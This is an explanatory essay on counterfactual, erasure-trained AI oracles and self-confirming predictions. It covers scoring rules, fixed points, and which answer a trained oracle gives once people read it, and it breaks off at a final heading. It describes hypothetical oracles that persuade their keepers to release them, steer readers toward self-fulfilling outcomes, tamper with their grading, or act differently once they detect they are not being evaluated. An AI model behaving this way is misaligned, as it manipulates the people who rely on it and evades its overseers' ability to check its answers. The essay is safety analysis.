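# Which self-confirming answer would an oracle trained only on unread answers give when its answers are read?

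## What is an erasure-trained oracle?

In AI safety research, an oracle is an AI system that answers questions and takes no other action. Many of its answers would be predictions, such as a company's profit next year or the probability that the company goes bankrupt. An erasure-trained oracle learns only from cases where nobody saw its answer before the outcome was known. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) proposed this design in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* and called it a "counterfactual oracle", a name later writers have mostly kept.

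Oracles appeal to safety researchers because they can influence the world only through the text or number they return. But people read those answers and act on them. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) gives two examples. In one, a trader asks an oracle for the price of a stock one week ahead. Everyone who hears the answer trades on it, and those trades may make the answer wrong when it would have been right if nobody had heard it. In the other, a respected oracle predicts that a company will go bankrupt within the week, investors lose confidence, and the company fails because of the prediction. An oracle graded on accuracy would get full marks for that prediction.

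### Grading a forecast

Designers grade forecasts with a scoring rule, a formula that turns the forecast and the outcome into a number. A good rule should reward honest forecasts. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, write S(P, Q) for the expected score of a forecaster who announces P when the outcome follows the distribution Q. The rule is strictly proper if S(Q, Q) ≥ S(P, Q), with equality only when P = Q. A forecaster who believes Q therefore maximizes their expected score only by announcing Q.

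For yes-or-no events a common choice is the Brier score. Let x be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not; the penalty for announcing the probability p is (p − x)², and lower is better. Suppose the true chance of rain is 0.7. Announcing 0.7 costs 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it stays dry, which averages out at 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Announcing 0.9 costs 0.01 or 0.81, an average of 0.25. Hedging is no better: 0.5 also averages 0.25. In general, if the true probability is q, the expected penalty for announcing p is

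q(1 − q) + (p − q)².

The first term measures how uncertain the event is, which a weather forecaster cannot change. Only the second term depends on the forecast, and it is zero when p = q.

An oracle with readers may also be able to change q. In the bankruptcy example, suppose, with invented numbers, that the company has a 0.3 chance of failing if left alone. The lowest expected penalty for a forecaster whom nobody hears is then 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. Now suppose that a public forecast of 0.99 would frighten lenders enough to make the company fail with probability 0.99. The expected penalty for that forecast is about 0.01. The scoring rule is the same and the forecast is even true, but the definition of a proper rule assumes that the announcement doesn't affect the outcome, and here it does.

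Rubi Hudson and Johannes Treutlein warn in *Underspecification of Oracle AI* that grading an oracle on accuracy rewards it for making the world more predictable, and that the most predictable worlds may be ones in which everybody is dead. The risk grows with the oracle's latitude because, as Holtman (2021) points out in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, a system with a lot of freedom in how it phrases an answer may find a phrasing that makes the answer come true.

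### Hiding the answer

Armstrong and O'Rourke started from a more dramatic fear than a tilted forecast. They imagined an oracle of unlimited intelligence, locked in a box, with a list of possible outputs of which at least one would eventually talk its keepers into letting it out. They gave escape the highest reward in their model, on purpose: a design that is safe under such assumptions should also be safe under milder ones. One crude remedy is to switch the machine off before anybody reads what it wrote. Persuasion then earns it nothing, but neither does a correct answer, and the oracle becomes useless. The counterfactual oracle keeps the switch-off and restores the reward for accuracy on rare occasions when no human is reading. A single round, or episode, goes like this:

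1. Someone asks for the value of a quantity F, specified exactly enough that a machine can look it up later.
2. The oracle produces an output, o.
3. With some small probability an "erasure" occurs, which means that no human will ever see o.
4. If there is no erasure, the operators shut the oracle down with a reward of 0, and only then read o.
5. If there is an erasure, an automatic system stores o, waits for F to become known from a source the designers chose beforehand, and pays out a score S(F, o) under a proper scoring rule.

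An episode of the last kind is an erased episode, and one in which people see the answer is a read episode. Armstrong and O'Rourke write the whole scheme as

R' = I_E R,

where R is the score for accuracy, E is the erasure event, and I_E is 1 if erasure happens and 0 otherwise. The multiplication by I_E does all the work. Whatever an answer might bring about through its readers, it brings about in episodes where the reward is zero, so the only way to a higher expected reward is a better score in the erased episodes.

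For that score to reward honesty, the answer must have no influence on F when erasure happens. Armstrong (2019), in *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions*, states this independence condition for a predictor with a history h of past observations. For every outcome x and any two predictions p and p′,

P(x | h, erasure, p) = P(x | h, erasure, p′).

If the answer is erased, the oracle's prediction doesn't affect the probability of the outcome. As with the weather forecaster, exactly one answer then gets the best expected score: the mean of F given erasure or, for a yes-or-no event, the event's probability given erasure. We call that probability the erased-world answer, a. Armstrong also noticed that the argument doesn't require a reward-seeking agent. It also works for an ordinary sequence predictor whose task is to predict the next observation on the assumption that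 erasure happens.

The independence condition describes the physical set-up, and the people running the oracle have to make it true. It fails if, for example, they respond to an erasure by putting the same question to a second oracle and reading its answer. The condition also limits what they can usefully ask. In Armstrong and O'Rourke's example, the oracle can learn to predict whether a medical treatment will work only if somebody tests the treatment in the erased episodes, where there is no recommendation to go on. The oracle must also be unable to tamper with the scoring machine. *Problems with Counterfactual Oracles* objects to a related assumption, about the off-switch, because a clever enough system might preserve itself somewhere while it is thinking. That is a serious objection to the claim that the design confines a superintelligence. It matters much less for a modest predictor that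 returns one number between 0 and 1, where the difficulty is which number it returns.

### What the answer means

The erased-world answer describes what would happen if nobody read it. Armstrong and O'Rourke show how reading the answer changes the outcome, using a toy market of 26 companies. One company will make a profit of 6 if no forecast is published. If a forecast is published, the profit becomes 70% of what it would have been plus 60% of the forecast. An oracle that has learned the erased-world answer announces 6, and the company earns 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8. The published forecast is therefore 1.8 too low, and further training on erased episodes won't fix this, because 6 is the correct answer in those episodes.

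Whether this is a defect depends on why people are asking. Holtman defends the design as a source of warnings. Someone who asks an oracle to name coming dangers hopes that people will act on the prediction and make it false, so the oracle should describe the future in which nobody reads its answer. Armstrong adds that the answer is easy to interpret because its definition doesn't refer back to the answer itself. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, thinks the answer describes the wrong world. Anyone who asks an oracle a question intends to read the reply, so the premise "assuming I never learn this answer" is false. People consult oracles so that the answers can influence what they do, and an investor who wants to know what will happen after a forecast appears is not helped by a number that leaves out the forecast's effect.

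The two positions conflict less than they seem to. If publishing an answer hardly affects the event, as with tomorrow's rain, the read and unread answers are nearly the same and the dispute makes little difference. If publishing it affects the event a great deal, a forecast of what will happen once people read the answer differs from a warning about what would happen if nobody read it, and an erasure-trained oracle is built to give the warning.

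### The same design as a causal diagram

*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, a paper from a group at DeepMind, expresses the argument in diagrams. A causal influence diagram has a node for each relevant variable (here the question, the answer, the state of the world and the reward) and an arrow wherever one variable influences another. The paper proves that a system can gain from controlling a variable only if a chain of arrows leads from that variable to the reward. In the diagram of an ordinary oracle, arrows run from the answer to the world and from the world to the reward, so the system can gain from influencing the world and can do so through its answer.

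The paper then redraws the counterfactual oracle with a biased coin flip that chooses between two modes. In "read mode", people see the answer and the reward is always 0, so no arrow leads into the reward. In "reward mode", nobody sees the answer, so no arrow leads from the answer to the world. A machine compares the answer with the truth and sets the reward to 1 or −1. The oracle therefore never has both the incentive and the ability to influence the world in the same episode.

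*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) gives a tidier version using a twin network, a diagram that contains two copies of the world. In the actual copy, people read the answer and react. In the counterfactual copy, nobody reads it, and the reward depends only on that copy. No chain of arrows leads from the actual world to the reward, so the oracle has no incentive to influence the actual world, including by making self-fulfilling prophecies.

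Both diagrams assume a system that acts to maximize the reward in the diagram, and they show what such a system could gain. They don't show whether training produces such a system. Everitt and colleagues say they treat the system as an agent because they expect this to predict its behaviour well.

### The same design as machine learning

An engineer could build something close to this without a box or an off-switch. Dai (2019) translated the proposal into familiar machine-learning terms in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, and the title contains most of the translation.

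The training is supervised. The model produces an output, a program measures the distance between that output and the correct label (the loss), and the training algorithm adjusts the model to reduce it. Dai first wrote that this rules out both self-confirming predictions and tampering with the score, but later added a note to the post retracting that confidence. A trained model could still act to influence its own grading if it had come to pursue low loss as a goal.

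The oracle does not influence its training labels. Engineers usually take this for granted, since whoever labels a photograph of a cat doesn't consult the classifier. But when the oracle predicts the future, its answer has to stay in protected storage until the label exists. People may read the question before then, but not the answer.

The oracle learns online, meaning its training never stops. The world changes, so a model trained only once would become outdated. Dai warns that the oracle may still perform badly, perhaps dangerously, while it catches up with a change.

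Finally, the training episodes are chosen at random. In this translation, "erasure" means only that the current episode was selected for the training set. The model must be unable to predict the selection. Paul Christiano, whom Dai quotes, guarantees that training cases and other cases will then look alike to the learner.

This is slower than training on historical records, because every training example has to wait for the outcome, and it deprives the operators of answers to questions they presumably cared about. As Rubi and Johannes explain, the advantage is that the model learns to answer live questions as though its output will stay hidden, even though people would normally read the answers. The erased episodes are a random sample of those questions, whereas historical records contain questions that nobody had put to an oracle.

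A current research programme pursues the same aim with a different method. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a predictor whose training must be "consequence-invariant", meaning that the training objective and every update depend only on a fixed dataset and on prior probabilities. The model's deployed answers never feed back into training, so the predictor needs no coin flip or hidden answers to keep the effects of read answers out of the training signal.

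### Where the training signal stops

In a read episode, R' is 0 whatever the oracle answers, so the formula ranks no answer above any other. Dai's translation excludes read episodes from the training set altogether. The model's output in a read episode depends on what it learned from the erased episodes and how that generalizes.

Everitt and colleagues assume that a supervised system, once deployed, goes on acting as if its answer had no effect on the outcome, "whether or not it does". Rubi and Johannes consider this an open question. They are mainly concerned with models trained on historical data, but their reason applies to erased episodes too. The training examples include no case in which the answer affected the outcome, so they fit a model that predicts the world without its answer just as well as one that predicts the world as it will really go. Dai also lists this as an unsolved problem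 under inner alignment, the problem of getting a model to pursue the objective its training rewarded.

In the toy market, a model might learn to announce the profit the company would make if nobody read the forecast. It might instead learn to announce the profit the company will make, given who reads the forecast. Both rules give 6 in an erased episode. In a read episode, the first still gives 6, while the second gives 10.5, the only figure that comes true when announced, since 4.2 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. If anything in the input reveals whether the episode is erased or read, the two rules earn identical scores throughout training. If nothing in the input reveals this, a model that always announces 10.5 has a squared error of 20.25 in every erased episode, and training will push it back towards 6. This market is an easy case because it has only one self-confirming answer for the second rule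 to give.

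## Why can an answer that is read have several correct values?

The toy market has only one self-confirming answer because each extra unit of forecast adds just 0.6 units of profit. When people react more strongly than that, there can be two or more answers that would each come true if the oracle gave them. How many there are depends on the reaction function, f(p), which is the probability that the event happens if the oracle announces p and people read it. f is flat for tomorrow's rain, and it rises with the announced chance of bankruptcy for the company with nervous lenders.

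An announced value p is self-confirming if f(p) = p, which makes it a fixed point of f. If we plot the resulting probability against the announced value, the fixed points are where the curve of f meets the diagonal.

### Why there is usually at least one

Economists were already debating in the 1950s whether a public forecast can be right if people can respond to it. In *The Predictability of Social Events*, Grunberg and Modigliani (1954) used a model of a commodity market to argue that it normally can. Herbert Simon made the same case for election forecasts that year. Both relied on Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which guarantees a fixed point for any continuous function that maps a closed, bounded interval into itself, and which also covers many variables at once.

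For a single probability, the proof is short. The gap f(p) − p can't be negative at p = 0, since f(0) is a probability, or positive at p = 1, since f(1) is at most 1. If f is continuous, the gap must therefore be zero for some p from 0 to 1, which means f(p) = p.

The proof doesn't locate that point. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that to find it, a forecaster must know the whole reaction function, including how far people will believe the forecast. A correct public forecast may therefore exist without any forecaster ever finding it.

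Critics have also questioned the assumption that f is continuous, and Harel (2026) collects their objections in *Self-defeating and self-fulfilling reactivity*. Shoppers treat a price of $40 differently from $39.99. In a town with ten voters, a candidate's share can take only eleven values. Voters who hear a forecast of 42.8752% remember 43%. I don't think these objections all matter equally for an oracle that announces probabilities. The chance of winning can vary smoothly even when the vote count can't, and rounding usually adds little error, because the rounded figure is still close to a fixed point and comes out nearly right unless f is very steep there.

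Sudden changes in behaviour can leave no correct answer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government rescues every company whose announced chance of failure is above 0.5, and that a company fails with probability 0.8 without a rescue and 0.1 with one. Any announcement up to 0.5 makes the true chance 0.8, and any higher announcement makes it 0.1, so no announcement is correct. Only downward jumps like this one can remove every fixed point. If a higher announcement never lowers the probability, a theorem of Alfred Tarski's guarantees a fixed point even when f jumps. Heitzig builds on this theorem, which requires monotonicity instead of the continuity that Brouwer's theorem requires.

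In a model of a whole economy under uncertainty, Jordan (1980), *On the predictability of economic events*, found that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist, even in otherwise well-behaved economies, unless it uses a very narrow class of data. Harel adds that people sometimes respond to a forecast with inventions that nobody could have foreseen. For example, a physicist forecasts that an asteroid will hit the Earth, and an engineer who believes the forecast invents a way to stop it. Harel concludes that nobody can define the reaction function in such a case. This objection seems weaker to me when the forecast is a probability, because a forecaster can estimate the chance that somebody will find a solution without knowing what the solution is.

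### When there are more

Suppose p and q are both fixed points, with p below q. Between them f rises by q − p, so its average slope is 1. A continuous reaction function whose slope is below 1 everywhere therefore has exactly one fixed point. Unless f(x) = x all the way between two fixed points, having several requires a stretch where raising the announcement by one percentage point raises the event's probability by more than one point.

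Palacio-Vera's model of crowds suggests where to look for such stretches. In the model, "trackers" do what they expect others to do, like depositors in a bank run, while "hermits" do the opposite, like drivers who avoid a road because they expect everyone else to take it. A crowd of trackers can make very different forecasts come true, because depositors have a reason to withdraw their money if they read that most others will, and a reason to leave it in the bank if they read that few will. Palacio-Vera finds that if such a crowd fully believes the forecaster, a correct public prediction can exist even where a correct private one does not.

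A fixed point also has a stability, which depends on the slope of f where the curve meets the diagonal. Imagine a forecaster who starts with some value, works out what would happen if people read it, switches to that figure, and repeats. If the first value misses the fixed point p* by a small error e, the next is

f(p* + e) ≈ p* + f′(p*) · e,

so each round multiplies the error by roughly the slope. When the slope lies between −1 and 1 the error shrinks and the fixed point is stable. When the slope is above 1 or below −1 the error grows. The basin of a stable fixed point is the set of starting values from which repeated correction leads to it.

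An unstable fixed point, if the oracle announces it exactly, is as correct a forecast as a stable one. But a forecaster who arrives at answers by repeated correction will almost never reach an unstable one.

### The founder's startup

Heitzig's example is a founder who asks an oracle how likely her startup is to succeed. Her investors will read the answer too, and it affects how much money they put in and how hard everyone works. The reaction function is

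f(p) = p + (p − 0.1)(p − 0.8)(p − 0.9)(−25p/12 − 25/36).

The three brackets after the first p are zero at 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9, so those are the fixed points. The last factor is negative for every p between 0 and 1, and it makes f rise steadily from 0.05 to 0.95.

| Announced p | Chance of success once people read it, f(p) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 |
| 0.1 | 0.10 |
| 0.2 | 0.15 |
| 0.4 | 0.31 |
| 0.6 | 0.54 |
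| 0.8 | 0.80 |
| 0.85 | 0.855 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.95 |

The slope is about 0.49 at 0.1 and about 0.79 at 0.9, so both answers are stable. At 0.8 the slope is about 1.17, so an announcement slightly below 0.8 produces an even lower chance of success, and one slightly above produces an even higher one. This makes 0.8 the border between the two basins.

If the oracle gives no answer, the startup succeeds with probability 0.4. This is the erased-world answer, a, and it is not a fixed point. An oracle that learned it would announce 0.4, the investors would read it, and the chance of success would fall to 0.31. The chance changes because a reflects how people act on their own hopes and guesses, not how they act after hearing a number, so f(a) need not equal a. On this curve the oracle would have to announce about 0.49 to leave the founder's chances at 0.4.

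So three answers would be correct once announced, and none of them is the answer rewarded in erased episodes. The founder would care a great deal which one she got, because her company will probably fail if the oracle announces 0.1 and probably succeed if it announces 0.9, even though either forecast would be truthful.

The example does need very trusting readers. Suppose people give the forecast a weight t and otherwise act as they would have without it, so that the chance of success is

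t · f(p) + (1 − t) · 0.4.

With t = 1 this is Heitzig's curve. There is only one correct announcement with t = 0.5, about 0.32, and still only one with t = 0.98, about 0.11. The two optimistic fixed points appear only when t is above roughly 0.99, because between 0.8 and 0.9 the original curve is never more than 0.005 above the diagonal. A steeper reaction function would keep its extra fixed points at lower levels of trust, but in general extra fixed points require readers to give the forecast a lot of weight. AI forecasts are starting to merit that weight. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by only 0.26 points per question, a statistically insignificant difference.

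### Forecasts that defeat themselves

Reactions to a forecast can also make it wrong. In the standard example, which Harel takes from the philosopher Roger Buck, an economist predicts a glut of wheat and a fall in its price. Farmers believe the forecast and plant something else, so the glut never arrives and the price may even rise. Such a forecast is self-defeating, because it would have been right if nobody had read it.

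Levmore (2026), in *Capital Markets and Oracles*, gives a smaller example, a teacher who warns a student that they are likely to fail a test. The student studies harder and passes. Put invented numbers on it, so that the student has a 0.8 chance of failing if nobody warns them, and

f(p) = 0.8 − 0.6p

if the teacher announces p. A warning of 0.8 cuts the chance of failure to 0.32, so the warning was wrong. There is still a correct announcement. If the teacher announces 0.5, the chance of failure is 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5. In fact a continuous f that falls as p rises always has exactly one fixed point, because the gap f(p) − p falls all the way and can only pass through zero once. This fits Grunberg (1986), in *Predictability and Reflexivity*, who restated the 1954 result as a claim about self-defeating forecasts: in most such cases at least one correct public prediction exists.

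The correct announcement is worse for the student, though, who fails half the time after hearing 0.5 and about a third of the time after hearing 0.8. Anyone who wants people to act on warnings has little reason to prefer the self-confirming figure. The teacher might prefer it, because a warning that works looks like a mistake and people may not believe the next one. Levmore concludes that nobody can properly judge a forecaster's skill unless the audience doesn't hear the forecasts or ignores them, or the event would have happened anyway. He would test forecasters in a black box with no announcements, which is close to what an erased episode does.

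### How bad can a self-confirming answer be?

Armstrong argues that there is no limit in principle. In his example, a rich donor has written your cause a cheque for £1,000,000 and may give up to £2,000,000. Before handing it over, the donor asks you to predict the amount, then tears up the cheque and writes one for £1 less than you predicted. The only accurate prediction is £0. If the donor instead adds £1 to your prediction, the only accurate prediction is £2,000,000. Neither the original cheque nor the size of the adjustment affects these results, so a penny has the same effect as £100. If the first donor were also a regulator who could fine you, the only accurate prediction would be the largest fine available.

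This happens because the donor follows the prediction pound for pound. On the graph, the reaction function runs parallel to the diagonal, £1 away from it, and the two meet only at the edge of the range. A weaker reaction has a milder version of the same effect. If the forecast's multiplier in the toy market were 0.9 instead of 0.6, and nothing else changed, the self-confirming answer would be 42 instead of 10.5. At 0.99 it would be 420, although the company would still earn 6 if nobody published a forecast. As the slope approaches 1, the fixed point can be arbitrarily far from the erased-world answer. A probability can't go beyond 0 or 1, but a small pessimistic bias in a reaction that otherwise follows the forecast closely can make near-certain failure the only correct answer.

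Accepting near misses doesn't help. In the donor's case, every prediction from £0 to £2,000,000 is accurate to within £1, so the accuracy requirement rules out none of them. On the founder's curve, any announcement from 0.76 to 0.93 is likewise within 0.01 of the truth.

Armstrong concedes that real donors don't behave like this. Donations usually come out of a longer process that a forecast barely affects, and he thinks the familiar self-fulfilling predictions, such as those in politics, mostly occur where events could already have easily gone either way. He worries more about forecasts that give people a new idea. Suppose the owner of a company that makes $100,000 a year asks an AI for next year's profit. If the answer is zero, the owner assumes some disaster is coming, gives up, and makes nothing. If the answer is ten million, the owner looks for a project that could earn that much, finds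 only a wild gamble, and puts all the money into it. In his most extreme case, the AI forecasts a profit of £192,116,518,914.20. Split into the numbers 19, 21, 16, 5, 18, 9, 14 and 20 and turned into letters, this spells SUPERINT. The owner reads this as a suggestion and builds a superintelligence, which earns exactly that amount.

The last story works only if the oracle models its readers extremely well and considers answers nobody would normally think of. The strange answer must also be at least as self-confirming as the dull ones. Armstrong doesn't suppose that the oracle is malicious or wants a superintelligence, only that it predicts the number would come true.

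A commenter objected that a naive sequence predictor could never learn to make self-confirming forecasts, because its past data contains no examples of forecasts that opened up new strategies or made themselves true. Armstrong partly agrees that this is a practical barrier, and says that a system with a long history of ordinary stock market forecasts is unlikely to suddenly make a highly manipulative one. But he thinks it could learn to do so gradually. People change their behaviour a little even in response to ordinary forecasts, so the predictor learns which ordinary forecasts confirm themselves best, and over time it gains experience of influencing people.

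I find the reply convincing for a predictor that learns from the results of forecasts people have read, but much less convincing for an erasure-trained oracle, which gets no feedback from read episodes and so can't learn from its readers' reactions. It could reach a strange self-confirming answer in a read episode only if it already knew enough about people to work out how they would react.

In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023) prove that a medical prediction model can harm a group of patients while its predictions continue to look good. Their example is hypothetical but medically realistic. A hospital gives radiotherapy to all its end-stage cancer patients. The side effects are severe, so it decides to treat only those likely to live longest, and it builds a model that predicts six-month survival from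 the growth rate of the tumour. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so the model gives them worse odds and the hospital stops treating them. But fast-growing tumours are the ones that respond to radiotherapy, so the hospital now withholds treatment from the patients who would benefit and treats those who don't.

An invented example shows why nobody notices. Suppose the two groups are the same size. Patients with slow-growing tumours survive with probability 0.7 whether treated or not, and those with fast-growing tumours survive with probability 0.5 if treated and 0.3 if not. A common measure of a medical model is the AUC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen survivor above a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting half. The AUC is about 0.60 while fast-growing tumours are treated. It rises to 0.70 when they no longer are, because survival then differs more between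 the two groups. Anyone monitoring the AUC would therefore see the model improve, even though more patients were dying.

van Amsterdam and colleagues call a model self-fulfilling if its AUC doesn't fall once doctors use it, which is a looser test than f(p) = p. In these numbers the model forecasts 0.5 for patients with fast-growing tumours and 0.3 of them survive. If the hospital retrains the model on its new records, though, the forecast becomes 0.3, the patients still go untreated, and the forecast is now exactly right. And if the hospital's rule were to treat anyone with a forecast above 0.4, both figures would be self-confirming for the same patient. A forecast of 0.5 gets her the treatment and comes true, and a forecast of 0.3 denies it to her and comes true as well.

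The paper also considers calibration. A model is calibrated if, for example, half the patients given a forecast of 0.5 survive. Checking calibration would have exposed the original model's error, since only 0.3 of those patients survived. But van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model fits the historical records perfectly and is still calibrated once doctors act on it, then using it either changed nobody's treatment or changed it only where treatment makes no difference. The same constraint applies to the founder's oracle. An answer of 0.4 could be correct both unread and read only if f(0.4) were 0.4, but f(0.4) is 0.31.

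## What does training on erased episodes settle, and what does it leave open?

In an erased episode the model receives an input x: the question, plus anything else it can see, such as the date and the day's news. It returns an answer m(x) that nobody reads. Write a(x) for the probability that the event then happens. With the Brier score, the training loss, which averages over erased episodes only, is

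L(m) = E[a(x)(1 − a(x)) + (m(x) − a(x))² | erased].

As with a single forecast, only the squared term depends on the model, and it is zero only if m(x) = a(x) for every input that occurs in erased episodes. So a model that can answer each input separately and trains for long enough learns to give the erased-world answer to all of them. Any other strictly proper scoring rule has its minimum at the same answers.

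Read episodes don't appear in the formula, so what the model does in them depends on whether their inputs look any different.

### When the model can't tell

Suppose the operators choose the erased episodes at random and nothing in the input indicates which ones they are. The founder's question then looks the same whether or not her investors will see the reply. The model computes its answer from the input, so it answers 0.4 in both cases rather than any of her three fixed points (0.1, 0.8 and 0.9). In erased episodes, the model's average loss would be 0.09 higher if it announced 0.1 instead of 0.4, 0.16 higher if it announced 0.8, and 0.25 higher if it announced 0.9. Training therefore pushes all three answers back towards 0.4.

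A cleverer model ends up in the same place. Suppose the operators erase one episode in a hundred, and the model knows this. An honest forecaster in that position would reason that people are almost certainly going to read the answer, and would look for a p such that

p = 0.01 × 0.4 + 0.99 × f(p).

On the founder's curve, an answer of about 0.11 is self-confirming, and it is an excellent forecast of what will happen, all things considered. But its loss in erased episodes is about 0.087 higher than the loss for 0.4, and the other 99 episodes don't count toward training.

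Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network on their toy market, and its error fell to zero in erased episodes but not in read ones, as the derivation predicts. In that market, a company that would earn v if the forecast went unread earns 1.3v once the public hears a forecast of v, so even a perfectly trained network is off by 0.3v in read episodes. Over the 26 companies, whose unread profits run from 0 to 25, that is a mean squared error of about 19. The network couldn't have learned to give the erased-world answer in training and a self-confirming answer to the public, because its only input in both cases was which company the question concerned.

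### Christiano's guarantee

The guarantee that Dai quotes from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano is the general form of this argument. In *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, Christiano offers random selection as a remedy for both a changing world and accidental correlations in the training data that don't hold elsewhere. He draws the sample only after the system has answered. If the system can't predict the draw and behaves well on the sample, it must behave well in general.

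Christiano was thinking about human feedback rather than forecasts. In *Human in counterfactual loop*, an autonomous system that needs a person's judgement consults the person only with some small probability, say 0.001%. It predicts the feedback the person would give whether or not it consults them.

Training on erased episodes is the best reply to the worry about self-confirming answers from oracles. It doesn't require the model to be benevolent, unintelligent or ignorant of its readers. A model that slanted its answers to influence people would have to slant them in erased episodes too, where there is nobody to influence and slanting makes the answers less accurate.

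The guarantee is less useful for an oracle than for Christiano's system. A person's judgement of a case is the same whether or not the coin sends the case to them, so an accurate prediction of it is accurate either way. But the founder's prospects depend on whether the answer is read. The guarantee ensures that the model gives 0.4 in both kinds of episode, though 0.4 is correct in only one of them.

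The guarantee is also only about averages. If the operators erase one episode in 100,000, readers will see an average of 99,999 answers to a new kind of question before one is used for training. That is fine if a bad answer is a nuisance, but not if a single one could start a bank run. Christiano thinks the full procedure is overkill in most cases, and would be surprised if researchers ever needed a cryptographically secure random number generator for it. He is surely right about ordinary classifiers, but a secure generator seems worth using for a model that might be able to predict a weak one, since it requires almost no extra resources.

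### Where the guarantee stops

The guarantee covers an input only if the operators sometimes erase episodes with that input. It still holds if the input merely hints that the answer will be read. Suppose people read 99.9% of the answers to questions asked on weekday mornings and 90% of the rest. Weekday-morning questions still occur in erased episodes, and the best answer to them there is still a(x). The model learns more slowly because these examples are rarer, but the minimum doesn't change. The guarantee holds even if a user writes "my investors will see your answer", as long as the operators erase some of the episodes that contain such remarks. The remark is false in those episodes, and the model learns to disregard it.

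What does break it is an input that never occurs in an erased episode. There are several ordinary ways to produce one.

The software may reveal the coin flip to the model. If the operators flip the coin in advance and send the erased questions down a separate channel, a missing user name or an odd timestamp could mark them. The model can then learn one rule for marked inputs and follow any rule at all for the others. Flipping the coin after the model answers prevents this, because the input cannot contain the result of a flip that hasn't happened. This precaution matters more as models improve. Bengio and colleagues list the ability to detect an evaluation among the documented behaviours of recent systems.

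Erasure may have ended by the time the model is used. Hiding answers is inconvenient, so a company might do it for a year, then freeze the model and sell it. The model will never have seen an erased episode with a later date. If it has simply learned to answer questions as it did before, it will carry on, since a later date alone doesn't call for a new rule. But if it can read in the news that the erasures have stopped, it has an input that distinguishes its present situation from all its training, and the loss formula doesn't determine what it does there.

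The oracle may be asked a kind of question whose answers are never erased, and so never used for training. Operators will be tempted to exempt urgent questions, since someone who needs to know whether a bank will survive the weekend doesn't want the answer erased. Readers also react most strongly to the answers to these questions. Other questions are too vague for an automatic system to score, so the operators could never have used them for training.

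The founder could ask outright, "How likely is success, given that my investors and I have read your reply to this question?" In an erased episode that condition is false, so no outcome can show whether the answer was right. If the operators leave the episode unscored, the model learns nothing from it. If they score it against what happened with nobody reading, they train the model to answer a different question. Erased episodes therefore can't teach a model to answer the founder's question, which Heitzig thinks is the one people should be asking.

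Finally, training may not have used a coin at all. Most predictors learn from historical records of a world in which they didn't exist, so nothing guarantees that a live user's question will look like the questions in those records.

### Rules that tie

In all five cases the oracle is what Rubi and Johannes call underspecified, meaning that several rules fit the training data equally well and more data of the same kind won't rule any of them out. Which rule the model learns depends on factors that aren't part of the loss, such as the architecture, the starting weights, and which rule is easier to represent.

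Four of the tied rules matter most here. Assume that the model can recognize when people will read its answer.

An erased-world reporter announces a(x) whether or not anybody will read it.

A truthful reporter announces what it believes will happen, given the announcement. If nobody reads the announcement, that is a(x). If people do read it, the reporter announces a fixed point, a value that is still right after they have read it. It doesn't compare the scores of different fixed points, so if there are several, something other than accuracy must determine which one it reaches.

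A score maximizer announces whatever earns the best expected score, taking into account how the announcement affects the outcome. When nobody reads the announcement, it has no effect, so under a proper scoring rule the best announcement is again a(x). Rubi and Johannes give an example of an event with self-confirming answers at 0.8 and 0.3. The truthful reporter has no preference between them, but the score maximizer chooses 0.8 because the outcome is less uncertain there, which makes the average Brier penalty 0.16 instead of 0.21.

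A score maximizer need not announce a fixed point. On the founder's curve, announcing 0 or 1 is slightly false but scores better than any true announcement. The fixed points at 0.1 and 0.9 each have an expected penalty of 0.09. If the oracle announces 0, she succeeds with probability 0.05, so the expected penalty is only 0.05. If it announces 1, she succeeds with probability 0.95, and the expected penalty is again 0.05.

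For the fourth rule, Rubi and Johannes imagine a model that has an accurate picture of the world, including the fact that people are consulting an oracle, but fails to recognize that it is the oracle. It therefore treats the published answer as a fact about another system. To predict the founder's chances, it first predicts what the oracle will tell her, then how she and her investors will respond. If it models the oracle in full detail, it finds a system that is also predicting an oracle, which is predicting another, and so on. A sufficiently capable model might end by announcing a fixed point of the whole regress, but nobody knows which one. Rubi and Johannes find this worrying, though less so than a deliberate choice, since the model may not be selecting the fixed point to achieve anything.

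The regress stops if the model doesn't recognize the oracle as itself and uses a simpler approximation of it. For example, if the model assumes that the oracle always outputs 0.6, it outputs f(0.6), which is about 0.54. This answer is unique but wrong, because the founder's actual chances after she reads it are about 0.47.

| Rule | What it tells the founder | Her chance of success afterwards |
|---|---|---|
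| Erased-world reporter | 0.4 | 0.31 |
| Truthful reporter | 0.1, 0.8 or 0.9 | as announced |
| Score maximizer (Brier score) | 0 or 1 | 0.05 or 0.95 |
| Predicts a copy, assumed to say 0.6 | 0.54 | 0.47 |

All four would say 0.4 in an erased episode that they recognized as one, and their training records would be identical.

Training tends to favour rules that are easy to represent, so simplicity might break the tie. The erased-world reporter may be the simplest because it needs only a(x), while the other three also need a model of how readers react to the oracle's answers, which doesn't improve the training score. But a capable predictor already has to know how people respond to public statements, because the news is full of polls, credit ratings and central bank forecasts. For such a predictor, "predict what will happen" may be the more natural rule, and "predict what would happen if nobody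 read this" may be a version that adds an exception. Neither argument is decisive, and the answer could well differ between a small network trained from scratch and a large language model trained on a decade of financial journalism.

### Consequence-blindness

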